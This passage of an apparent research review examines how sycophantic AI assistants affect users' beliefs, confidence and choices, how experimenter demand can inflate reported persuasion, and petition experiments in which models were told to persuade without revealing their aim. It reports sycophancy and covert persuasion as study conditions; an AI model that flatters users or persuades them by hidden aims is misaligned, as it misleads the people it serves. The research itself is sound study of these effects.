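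| Assistant | Correct after repeated challenges | Discussions where opinion changed | Where opinion moved away from neutral | Where confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The assistants' benchmark scores differ enormously, but people changed their opinions at about the same rate with each assistant. With roughly 50 people per assistant, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the differences in benchmark scores.

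The changes did go in different directions. About half of the changes with the objective assistant were away from neutral, compared with three quarters with the uninstructed one. Naveed and Fain also report that, relative to the uninstructed assistant, the objective one moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the three statements. This would happen if most participants began in favour and the assistant argued back, but also if the assistant were simply sceptical of all three proposals, so it doesn't show that people moved away from their own views.

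The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Confidence fell more often with both the objective and the strongly sycophantic assistants than with the uninstructed one, which a simple effect of agreement would not explain. Average confidence rose with all four assistants, but without a control conversation there is no way to tell whether they caused the rise.

### Why agreement raises certainty without adding evidence

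Batista and Griffiths offer an explanation that does not require users to be vain or careless. Suppose a bag contains either 80% red balls or 80% blue ones, and 1,000 people each think it 60% likely that the bag is mostly red. Matching those odds, 600 guess red and 400 guess blue. Each person then asks an assistant to draw a ball. An honest assistant draws from the real bag, while a sycophantic one draws from an imaginary bag that matches the person's guess.

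By Bayes' rule, seeing a red ball should raise a person's belief in "mostly red" from 60% to 86%, and seeing a blue ball should lower it to 27%. If the bag is mostly blue, 20% of the people with the honest assistant see red and 80% see blue. Their average belief in "mostly red" falls to 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 27% = 39%, which is closer to the truth.

With the sycophantic assistant, 560 people see red (80% of the 600 and 20% of the 400) and 440 see blue. Their average belief is then 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27% = 60%, the same as before, whatever is in the bag. More generally, if people choose a hypothesis h* in proportion to their belief in it, and the assistant draws data from p(d | h*), then their average belief after updating, E[p(h | d)], equals their earlier belief, p(h).

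As a group, these people have learned nothing, but many of them will feel that they have. Suppose someone guesses red and then sees three red balls in a row, all chosen to match her guess. If she thinks they were drawn from the bag, she should be 99% sure that her guess was right.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 supplied new sequences, and participants restated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right.

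| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most guesses were wrong, so losing confidence was usually the right response. People who used GPT-5.1 with its ordinary behaviour ended up about as confident and about as mistaken as people whose AI deliberately confirmed their guesses. In another group, whose AI was told to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery alone doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The size of the confidence drop among people shown random sequences is less certain, because 16% of them never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of people shown sequences that fitted their guess. Participants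 also had little at stake in a rule about numbers.

### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a benchmark of quarrels, in which people do have something at stake. It consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

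The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

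The experiments had no neutral group and no group without AI advice, so they cannot show whether endorsement made people more self-righteous or criticism made them less so. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or had no AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their perspective than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, talking once with a sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than talking with a neutral AI did. Blaming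 the other person is different from believing you are in the right, but these results suggest that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism in the comparison group.

The same project has some evidence on whether people still want another view. Among 592 participants, those who had talked with a sycophantic AI felt 0.26 SD more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough than those who had talked with a neutral AI. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. These are feelings about a conversation that had not happened. A stronger test would offer people a second opinion and count how many took it.

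An assistant's influence has to be measured separately from users' opinions of it. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement of the conflict about as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, which reports a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered people's moral trust in the model by 0.18 SD and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 SD, but the 0.08 SD drop in their sense of being in the right was not significant.

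That is weaker evidence of a gap than the title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the last effect runs from −0.19 to +0.03, so the warning may have reduced the model's influence about as much as it reduced trust. The interval also includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as important.

### Choices

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions, most of them for real money. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a share fund, giving money to a stranger, or estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants first reported which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately without a chat, after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

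The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet it brought users with opposite leanings closer together. The average choices of the two groups were 1.03 SD apart without a chat and 0.81 SD apart with the assistant, which moved each group about 0.11 SD towards the other. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the assistant to drive the groups further apart. With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as with no chat.

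Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, even as their choices became more moderate. Researchers who measured only confidence might have mistaken this for entrenchment. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary assistant did not significantly change how sure people were that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards. Some of the added confidence was justified, since people's errors shrank by 0.12 SD in tasks with a correct answer. But in the number puzzle, people grew more confident without getting closer to the rule.

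The two studies may be compatible. Batista and Griffiths assume that users take the assistant's examples as a fair sample. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect an assistant to take their side discount its agreement but still learn from whatever else it tells them. They found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which supports this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks rarely involved a person's identity or conduct, so the results don't rule out harm in quarrels or politics.

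### What a benchmark would need to add

To support a claim about users, a sycophancy benchmark would need to recruit real people with their own opinions and have them rate those opinions, and their confidence in them, before and after the chat. It would need one group that uses a neutral assistant and another that uses none, because an ordinary assistant can look harmful when compared with a critical one. It would also need to report results separately by starting view, and to give participants a choice to make and a real chance to hear the other side.

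Researchers could avoid repeating all of that for every new model by showing once that a text-based score predicts what happens to people, then using the score alone. This requires evidence on efficacy as well as propensity, and Conlon and Schwardmann provide some. Across their tasks, for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of supportive considerations, the gap between people with opposite leanings narrowed by about 0.11 SD less. That share predicted the narrowing better than agreement or flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed attitudes.

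A rough linear extrapolation from Conlon and Schwardmann's two assistants suggests that an assistant would start to drive people apart when about 80% of its considerations were supportive, though the threshold probably varies by subject. They also scored the opening replies of 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them favoured the user's side, but about three quarters did so less than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. The experiment used only GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so whether the score predicts other models' effects on people is still untested.

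## Testing whether a reported change of mind is sincere

Suppose a man rates a carbon tax 50 out of 100 before a persuasive chat with an AI and 60 afterwards. He may now like the tax more, or he may have moved the slider for reasons that have little to do with it.

### Why a rating can move when a belief does not

A participant who reports a change of mind may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects", who work out the hypothesis from the clues they have and then help to confirm it. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) gives the example of a man who divides $10 between himself and a stranger. Without this pressure, he would give $4 whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. But he thinks the researcher wants generosity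 when the stranger knows and selfishness when the stranger doesn't, so he gives $5 in the first case and nothing in the second. The experiment shows an effect of $5 when the true effect is zero.

In general, the measured effect equals the true effect, plus the demand effect in the treatment group, minus the demand effect in the control group. The demand effects cancel out if they are equal, but we have little reason to expect that they are in a persuasion experiment. After an AI argues for a carbon tax for ten minutes, participants can easily tell which answer the researchers hope for, while a control conversation about recycling gives them no hint of it.

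The man may instead have changed his rating to be polite to the AI. After it has answered his objections in detail, giving the same rating as before can feel rude.

The chat can also change how he reads the scale. If the AI told him about a much harsher tax in another country, the one under discussion may now seem mild. He might then answer 60 for the same opinion he earlier rated 50.

Some people answer survey questions to show loyalty, usually to a party. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans the same small declines in unemployment and inflation, mentioning either President Obama or a Republican Congress, and asked whether things had got better, got worse or stayed about the same. On a scale where "better" counts as 100 and "worse" as 0, mentioning the opposing party lowered ratings by 5.2 to 9.5 points. Everyone saw the same figures, so the gap doesn't necessarily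 mean they believed different facts. They may have been defending their side, or using a stricter standard for "better" when the other side might get the credit. A chatbot that links a policy to a party could move ratings in the same way.

A wish to seem consistent can hide a real change of mind or exaggerate one. Someone who remembers answering 50 may stay close to it to avoid looking fickle, while someone who has conceded three points to the AI may feel obliged to raise the rating. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* tested whether people asked the same question twice stick to their first answer or treat the second question as a chance to revise it. Two survey experiments favoured revision.

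Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommended before-and-after designs "whenever possible". *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that this advice rests on six experiments, all on convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. A conversation also gives people much more to be consistent with than a survey page does.

### Demand treatments

De Quidt and colleagues propose creating demand on purpose, in both directions, and measuring how far answers move. In the weak version, researchers tell some participants that they expect people who see these instructions to give, say, more money than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. In the strong version, they say that giving more, or less, would "do us a favor". If these messages affect answers more than the hints already in the experiment do, the answer people would give if they weren't trying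 to please the researchers lies between the two results.

The same idea gives bounds on a treatment effect. The lower bound compares a treatment group pushed to answer lower with a control group pushed to answer higher, and the upper bound does the reverse. In this invented example, people rate a carbon tax after a persuasive chat or a control conversation.

| Invented average ratings, 0–100 | Persuasive chat | Control chat |
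|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 60 | 50 |
| Told "we expect higher ratings" | 62 | 52 |
| Told "we expect lower ratings" | 58 | 49 |
| Asked for higher ratings as a favour | 68 | 57 |
| Asked for lower ratings as a favour | 53 | 42 |

The ordinary estimate is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The weak messages give a lower bound of 58 − 52 = 6 and an upper bound of 62 − 49 = 13, so demand could explain part of the effect but not all of it. The strong messages give bounds of 53 − 57 = −4 and 68 − 42 = 26, which don't show whether the chat had any effect. Researchers therefore want the weakest message that is still stronger than the experiment's own hints.

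In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks from economics, answers differed by an average of 0.13 SD between the weak "more" and "less" messages and 0.6 SD between the strong ones. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without pay for each point. The effect of pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 SD based on the weak messages, and between 0.23 and 1.21 SD based on the strong ones, a wider range that still excludes zero.

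Applying these figures to AI persuasion gives a rough range for each effect. The distance between the two bounds is the sum of how far the two groups moved, which is 0.26 SD for the average weak result. If the ordinary estimate is in the middle of the range, the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation about basic income becomes 0.23 to 0.49 SD, which is still clearly positive. An effect of 0.10 SD becomes −0.03 to 0.23 SD, so it could be due entirely to demand.

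The main drawback is the need for extra groups, which testing the same people twice can reduce. De Quidt and colleagues also had people do a task normally and then repeat it with a strong message, and got much the same estimates as from separate groups. About 65% changed their responses in the direction requested, 30% did not change them, and 5% changed them in the opposite direction. The last group matters because the bounds fail if too many people defy the researcher.

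A more serious difficulty for persuasion studies is that the message must outweigh the hints already present about what the experimenters want. The researchers argue that even their weak messages do this in typical experiments, but their own tasks had no persuader. After ten minutes of argument in favour of a tax, one sentence saying that the experimenters expect lower ratings may not convince anyone that they really want low ratings. Reading that sentence before the chat could also change the opinion being measured, by making people more suspicious of the AI's arguments, so it would be safer to show it afterwards.

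### Does knowing the hypothesis matter?

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found much less evidence of demand effects. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some participants the hypothesis in advance. One experiment tested whether people prefer a news story when it comes from an outlet friendly to their party, and another whether an article that stresses free speech makes people more willing to allow a white supremacist rally.

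Telling people the hypothesis did not make the treatment effects larger. Offering some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported it changed the effects in some experiments, but made no detectable difference when all the experiments were pooled.

Mummolo and Peterson's result is compatible with the movement that de Quidt and colleagues saw. De Quidt and colleagues measured how far answers moved within a group, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the difference between groups changed. If a message raises everyone's answers by 0.1 SD, the difference between groups stays the same.

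Inattention is another possible reason for the null result. A third of participants who were told nothing picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis outright raised correct guesses by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, which still left many people guessing wrong. *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses the finding alongside Gaurav Sood's work on noise in online surveys and raises the possibility that demand effects were missing only because participants weren't reading closely.

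Mummolo and Peterson's result, and their reasons for it, don't carry over easily to AI persuasion. Participants in a chat are probably more attentive than survey respondents, because they have to read and reply. Mummolo and Peterson argue that people in a survey experiment see only one version of the material and would have to imagine the others to work out which answer would help the researcher. A persuasive chatbot makes this easier to work out because it argues openly for a conclusion. They also argue that online surveys remove the researcher, whose tone and manner can reveal the expected answer in a laboratory. In a chatbot study, participants are again interacting with someone, or something, that could give such cues.

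de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, review the evidence since then and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem and that its likely impact is limited. That is a reasonable starting assumption for economic games and survey texts. For a conversation whose whole purpose is to change the rating that follows, it needs separate evidence.

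### Concealed follow-ups

Researchers can also ask the question again in a survey that participants don't connect with the chat. A few days later, participants receive an invitation to what looks like a different study, with a new title and layout, and find the carbon tax question among twenty others. People who raised their rating only to please the researchers or the AI have little reason to repeat it in a survey that seems to come from someone else. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) describe a design of this kind in *The Design of Field Experiments with Survey Outcomes*, and Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023) discuss disguised follow-up surveys in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*.

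Milder versions hide the study's purpose but not the connection. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study by Druckman and Leeper that asked an important question only in the last of several surveys, so that participants would not feel pressure to keep their answers stable. In another study, Kam told participants that research on racial attitudes was about "people and places in the news".

One weakness is that the concealed survey also comes later, so either the delay or the concealment could explain a different result. Suppose a chat raises ratings by 10 points immediately, but the concealed survey a week later finds a rise of only 5. The other 5 points could have been politeness or a sincere opinion that faded. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning people to take either the concealed survey or one openly connected to the chat, both on the same day. If the open survey finds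 a rise of 7 points, 3 have faded and the other 2 appear only when people know who is asking. An effect that lasts a week is some evidence of sincerity, but a loyal partisan or someone who reads the scale differently could give the same answer in both surveys.

Some participants also drop out before the second survey. If 600 of 1,000 answer it, the margin of error grows by about 29%, and the result may be biased if those who disliked the AI are less likely to return. Those who do return may recognise the question. De Quidt and colleagues point out that researchers who hide their purpose can't be sure they succeeded, or that participants aren't acting on some other guess about the purpose. The disguise is also mildly deceptive, so researchers have to plan for consent and explain afterwards how the surveys are connected.

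### Payment for accuracy

Money can give people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a man thinks it 70% likely that a country's emissions fell after it introduced a carbon tax. The researchers will look up the answer and pay him, in dollars, under the *quadratic rule*:

payoff = 1 − (report − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if emissions fell and 0 if they did not. Suppose a participant believes there is a 0.7 probability that they fell. If he reports 0.7, he gets $0.91 if they fell and $0.51 if they didn't, so he expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79. If he reports 0.9 to please the researchers, he gets $0.99 or $0.19, so he expects 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = $0.75.

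For any belief *p* and report *r*, the expected payoff in dollars is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when the report equals the belief. An honest report therefore has the highest expected payoff, but the advantage is small. Exaggerating by 0.1 lowers the expected payoff by one cent, and exaggerating by 0.2 lowers it by four.

A small wish to please can easily outweigh a few cents. De Quidt and colleagues model this wish as a benefit that rises steadily with the answer. Suppose that moving his report from 0 to 1 as a favour to the researchers would be worth 20 cents to the man. With a prize of *M* dollars, his best report is then p + 0.20 / (2M), which is 0.80 for a $1 prize and 0.725 for a $4 prize. Payment reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it, so researchers need a substantial prize if they expect a strong wish to please.

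The rule also depends on people caring only about the average payoff. Reporting 0.5 pays $0.75 whatever the outcome, so a cautious person may choose it over a gamble that pays $0.79 on average, and therefore appear less convinced than they are.

Bullock and colleagues (2015), cited by Mummolo and Peterson, found that bonuses of about 25 cents halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Much of that gap may therefore have reflected party loyalty rather than belief, although people could also have thought harder when money was at stake.

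Paying participants for correct answers only works for questions with answers that researchers can check. It can test beliefs about facts, such as whether emissions fell, but not attitudes or preferences, such as support for a carbon tax. In studies of AI persuasion, if the same researchers supply the chatbot and mark the answers, participants may assume that the chatbot's claims match the answer key and agree with it to earn money. Naming an independent source for the answers before the chat would help.

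### List experiments

A *list experiment* hides what each person thinks, even from the researchers. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. EGAP's guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes this method for studying sensitive attitudes and behaviour.

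To measure persuasion, researchers need both lists after both kinds of chat. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people, 250 in each combination.

| Invented averages | Persuasive chat | Control chat |
|---|---|---|
| Four statements | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Five statements | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Implied agreement with the fifth | 40% | 30% |

In a list experiment with 1,000 people, an estimated effect of 10 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from −15 to +35 points if the counts have a standard deviation of 1. Asking the same people directly would give an interval from 4 to 16 points. The list experiment would need about 18 times as many participants to be as precise.

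The list experiment also doesn't protect everyone's privacy, because someone who agrees with all five statements, or with none, reveals their answer to each one. More importantly, the list protects people who fear being judged, but it doesn't stop anyone from adding one to their count to help the researchers. The method would suit a study of whether a chatbot makes people more hostile to a minority, where honest answers are embarrassing, but it is an expensive way to remove a small source of error from a study of opinions on carbon taxes.

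Randomised response, another method in the guide, would roughly double the margin of error in the example above instead of quadrupling it. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from those who tossed heads and the other 20 from the half who tossed tails, so true agreement is about 40%. The method depends on people following the instructions, and some may refuse to say "yes" to an opinion they dislike when the coin lands heads.

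### Whether a change spreads

A real change of belief should affect other things the person thinks. Suppose that before chatting with an AI, a woman says it is 40% likely that rent control reduces building. She also says that a housing shortage in ten years is 80% likely if it does and 30% likely if it doesn't. Her overall estimate for a shortage should be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. If the chat raises her belief that rent control reduces building to 70%, that estimate should rise to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%, even if the AI never mentioned a shortage. Someone who changes one answer out of politeness has less reason to work out how the other should change.

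Changes in belief often have little detectable effect on attitudes. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), an early version of a study by the political scientists Yamil Velez, Patrick Liu and Scott Clifford, notes that fact-checks reliably change what people believe but have negligible effects on their attitudes. People may be conceding the fact without meaning it. Another possibility, which Velez, Liu and Clifford suggest, is that the facts in question often matter little to the attitude.

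*Beyond Belief Change* (Velez, Liu and Clifford 2026, final version) tests this with a language model. The model first talks with each participant about an issue they care about and draws out a "focal belief", which the participant describes as central to their view. For example, a woman who opposes immigration might say that it lowers wages. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to read a counterargument to the focal belief, a counterargument to a relevant "distal" belief the participant did not mention (in this example, a belief about crime), or a placebo.

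In two large online experiments, the counterarguments weakened both focal and distal beliefs, and the effects lasted at least ten days. Attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the counterargument targeted a focal belief.

Both counterarguments oppose the participant's side, so participants could infer roughly the same hoped-for answer from either one. If they were only trying to please, their attitudes should have moved by similar amounts. Their attitudes moved more when the counterargument attacked a reason participants had given, which suggests that changes in belief explain part of the shift.

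A wish to be consistent could produce the same pattern, however. Someone who has just told an AI that wages are her main reason for opposing immigration, and then concedes the point about wages, may feel awkward about leaving her attitude unchanged. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the change persisted over ten days. A stricter test would also measure unmentioned beliefs that should follow from the new one, and a few that should not change. If all of these beliefs change, a general tendency to agree is the better explanation.

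If a reported change of mind spreads to related beliefs, that is evidence that it is sincere. A failure to spread is weaker evidence that it is insincere, because people hold plenty of beliefs that don't fit together, and a sincere new opinion may stay isolated, as Festinger guessed.

Other AI studies have measured outcomes beyond the claim under discussion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of AI persuasion and found that each changed attitudes to an issue and increased support for candidates who shared the AI's position. But the issue and the candidates' positions are closely linked, so participants who guessed the study's purpose could have changed both answers to fit it without changing their minds.

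Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short dialogues AI reduce belief antisemitic conspiracy theories*, recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and measured both their belief in the theory and their attitudes towards Jews. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced the belief. Attitudes towards Jews are a poor test of sincerity here, because someone who has just heard an antisemitic theory rebutted knows which answer sounds decent. A better test would measure a factual belief that the theory supports but the conversation didn't mention.

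### Checks in AI persuasion studies

Few AI persuasion studies have used any of these checks. Noels and colleagues sort the studies in their survey by features such as before-and-after ratings and later follow-ups, but have no category for tests for demand effects. Conlon and Schwardmann's study, in which participants made decisions with real money, comes closest to payment for accuracy. People's errors shrank in its tasks with a correct answer, which politeness alone would not explain.

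Some experimental designs make it harder to tell whether a reported change of mind is sincere. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated a claim, read an AI's response to it, and were then asked to re-evaluate their belief "based on the AI's output". Each person did this 24 times. The second rating may show how well people followed that instruction as much as what they believed. People moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, but this is weaker evidence against simple agreement than it seems. The researchers found that it often happened because people had misread which side the AI was on, so some of them may have been trying to agree with it.

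Shen and colleagues took precautions against what they call "compliance artifacts" in their study of GPT-4o with hidden aims. Participants answered distractor questions at the start, and after the chat they described in their own words what had influenced them. Hiding the model's aim probably helped more than either step, since it is harder to please someone whose wishes you don't know. The distractor questions came before the chat, so they could not separate it from the second rating. Written reflections help researchers see what reasons people give, but people can also write those reasons out of politeness.

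A more direct way to test whether people report a change of mind out of politeness is to vary who they think is persuading them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people with a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief talked with an AI that argued against it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described it as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell significantly, with no significant differences between the versions. If politeness explained much of the fall, confidence should have fallen more when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The test can't show whether participants wanted to please the researchers, who were the same in every version.

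Another test is to give the AI opposite goals. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the AI tried to strengthen some participants' political views and weaken others', while a third group had a non-political chat. The persuasive conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it. If participants were just going along with the AI, their confidence should have moved in both directions. The difference could have two other explanations. People who start out very confident have little room to become more so, and participants may infer from a conversation about a contested issue that a thoughtful person would sound less sure. The result also fits poorly with the gun control experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which chatbots that validated people's views made them more certain.

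Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, used GPT-3 to write personalised arguments against each participant's position on an issue that mattered deeply to them. Participants became more extreme in their original view when the arguments were vitriolic, but not when the tone was milder. People who only wanted to please would not have reacted this way, so the finding rules out the possibility that participants always report agreement out of politeness. However, polite agreement would be most likely when the persuasion is civil, as it is with most chatbots.

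In the basic income experiment, one open conversation shifted attitudes far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did. Demand effects could explain this gap, because people can only go along with an aim they have noticed. The covert assistant may also have been less persuasive, since it never made a sustained case. Adding a demand treatment after the open conversation would show how much of its effect depends on what people think the researchers want. This would require one extra sentence and a larger sample.

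## Measuring what people do after talking with an AI

Researchers often use actions, such as signing a petition or giving away money, as a check on reported opinions, because these actions require more of a person than moving a slider on a survey. But people can act without having changed their minds, and vice versa.

### The petition experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from two experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, one with 8,000 UK adults in September 2025 and one with 9,950 in March 2026. About 3,200 people took part in both, so the total is 14,779 different people.

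A computer assigned each person one of eight real petitions, such as the Woodland Trust's call for UK governments to protect trees or Refugee Action's call to end the ban on work for people seeking asylum. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated both again. A pop-up form then invited them to sign with their name and email address, which it sent straight to the petition's website. The petition did not depend on the answers a person had just given, which avoids the main problem with the petition in Akbulut and colleagues' study.

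About a fifth of participants had a control conversation. For the rest, the model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

In the first experiment, some people heard facts about the petition, some heard facts about the organisation, and others talked with a model given a random prompt from a pool of 200. Participants had three other ways to act. They could give away part of a bonus worth between £0.50 and £4, click a button repeatedly to earn the organisation 3p a click, up to £3, or redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The last option makes the results easier to interpret, because people who only want to look generous can choose GiveWell without supporting the cause.

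The second experiment compared eight strategies. In one, the model gave facts about the issue, and in another it gave evidence of what a single person's action achieves. Five others were aimed at the decision to act. In these, the model stirred up outrage, helped the participant plan when and how to sign, described them as a person who acts on their values, had them imagine regretting that they did nothing, or led them step by step from a shared value to a pledge. In the eighth, the model had descriptions of the other seven and could use any of them.

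Persuasion raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of people who signed rose from about 21% to 40%, nearly doubling. The effect may have been larger in the second experiment because of the strategies aimed at action, but some of the models were also newer, and two of the eight petitions were different.

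In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD, and a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for little of the 19.7-point rise in signing. In the study of students facing a graduation exam, attitudes correlated with single acts at up to .43, or .74 among the students with the most at stake. With a correlation of .43, a 0.15 SD rise in support predicts a 0.15 × 0.43 = 0.065 SD rise in signing. When 21% of people sign, one standard deviation of signing is √(0.21 × 0.79) = 0.41, or 41 percentage points, so the predicted rise is under 3 points. Even with a correlation of .74, the predicted rise is only 4.5 points.

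Most of the extra signatures therefore need another explanation. The cause could still be psychological, such as greater certainty or a sense of urgency that a 7-point rating of support doesn't measure.

### Comparing the prompts

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also asked whether the prompts that changed attitudes more produced more signatures. They estimated each condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, then correlated the two. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. They took this as a sign that changing people's minds and getting them to act are distinct processes.

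The correlations are too imprecise to carry that conclusion. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert a correlation *r* into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for *n* conditions. For the second experiment, z is 0.18 and its standard error is 1 / √5 = 0.45. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.69 to 1.06, which converts back to a correlation between −0.60 and 0.79. The same steps give −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment. If we pool the two, the estimate is 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one.

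Few experiments have enough conditions to estimate the correlation much more precisely. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), on climate advocacy, tested 17 interventions, which is a lot for one study. Even with 17, a correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to 0.48.

Noise in the estimates can also weaken the measured correlation between the strategies' effects on attitudes and on signing. Each strategy in the second experiment had about 1,000 participants, of whom about 40% signed, so each signing rate has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. If the strategies' true effects on signing also had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about half the variance in the measured effects would be noise. If noise also made up half the variance in the measured effects on attitudes, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.4.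 The reduction would be smaller if the chance errors in the two measures were positively correlated, which is possible because the same people supply both.

Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero between conditions wouldn't show that the people who signed and the people who changed their minds were different people. In an invented example, three strategies each reach 1,000 people.

| Invented numbers | Changed their minds | Extra signatures | Extra signatures from people who changed their minds |
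|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 400 | 170 | 170 |
| Strategy B | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Strategy C | 200 | 170 | 170 |

The correlation between the first two columns is exactly zero, even though every extra signature came from someone who had changed their mind. This is because the strategies differ both in how many people's minds they change and in how often changing someone's mind leads them to sign, and these differences cancel out here.

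Despite these objections, the second experiment still supports a narrower finding, that information changed attitudes most and increased signing least. This compares individual prompts, each tested on a large group, so it doesn't depend on a correlation across eight points. A developer who tested prompts only on attitudes would have picked the wrong one for getting signatures. The mistake would have lost few signatures, though, because all eight strategies increased signing and the differences between them were small. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a difference between two of them is about 4 points.

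### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political campaigners distinguish between *persuasion*, in the narrow sense of winning over people who disagree or don't care, and *mobilisation*, getting people who already agree to act. For example, a canvasser might persuade a Labour voter to vote Conservative, or mobilise a Conservative who might otherwise have stayed at home.

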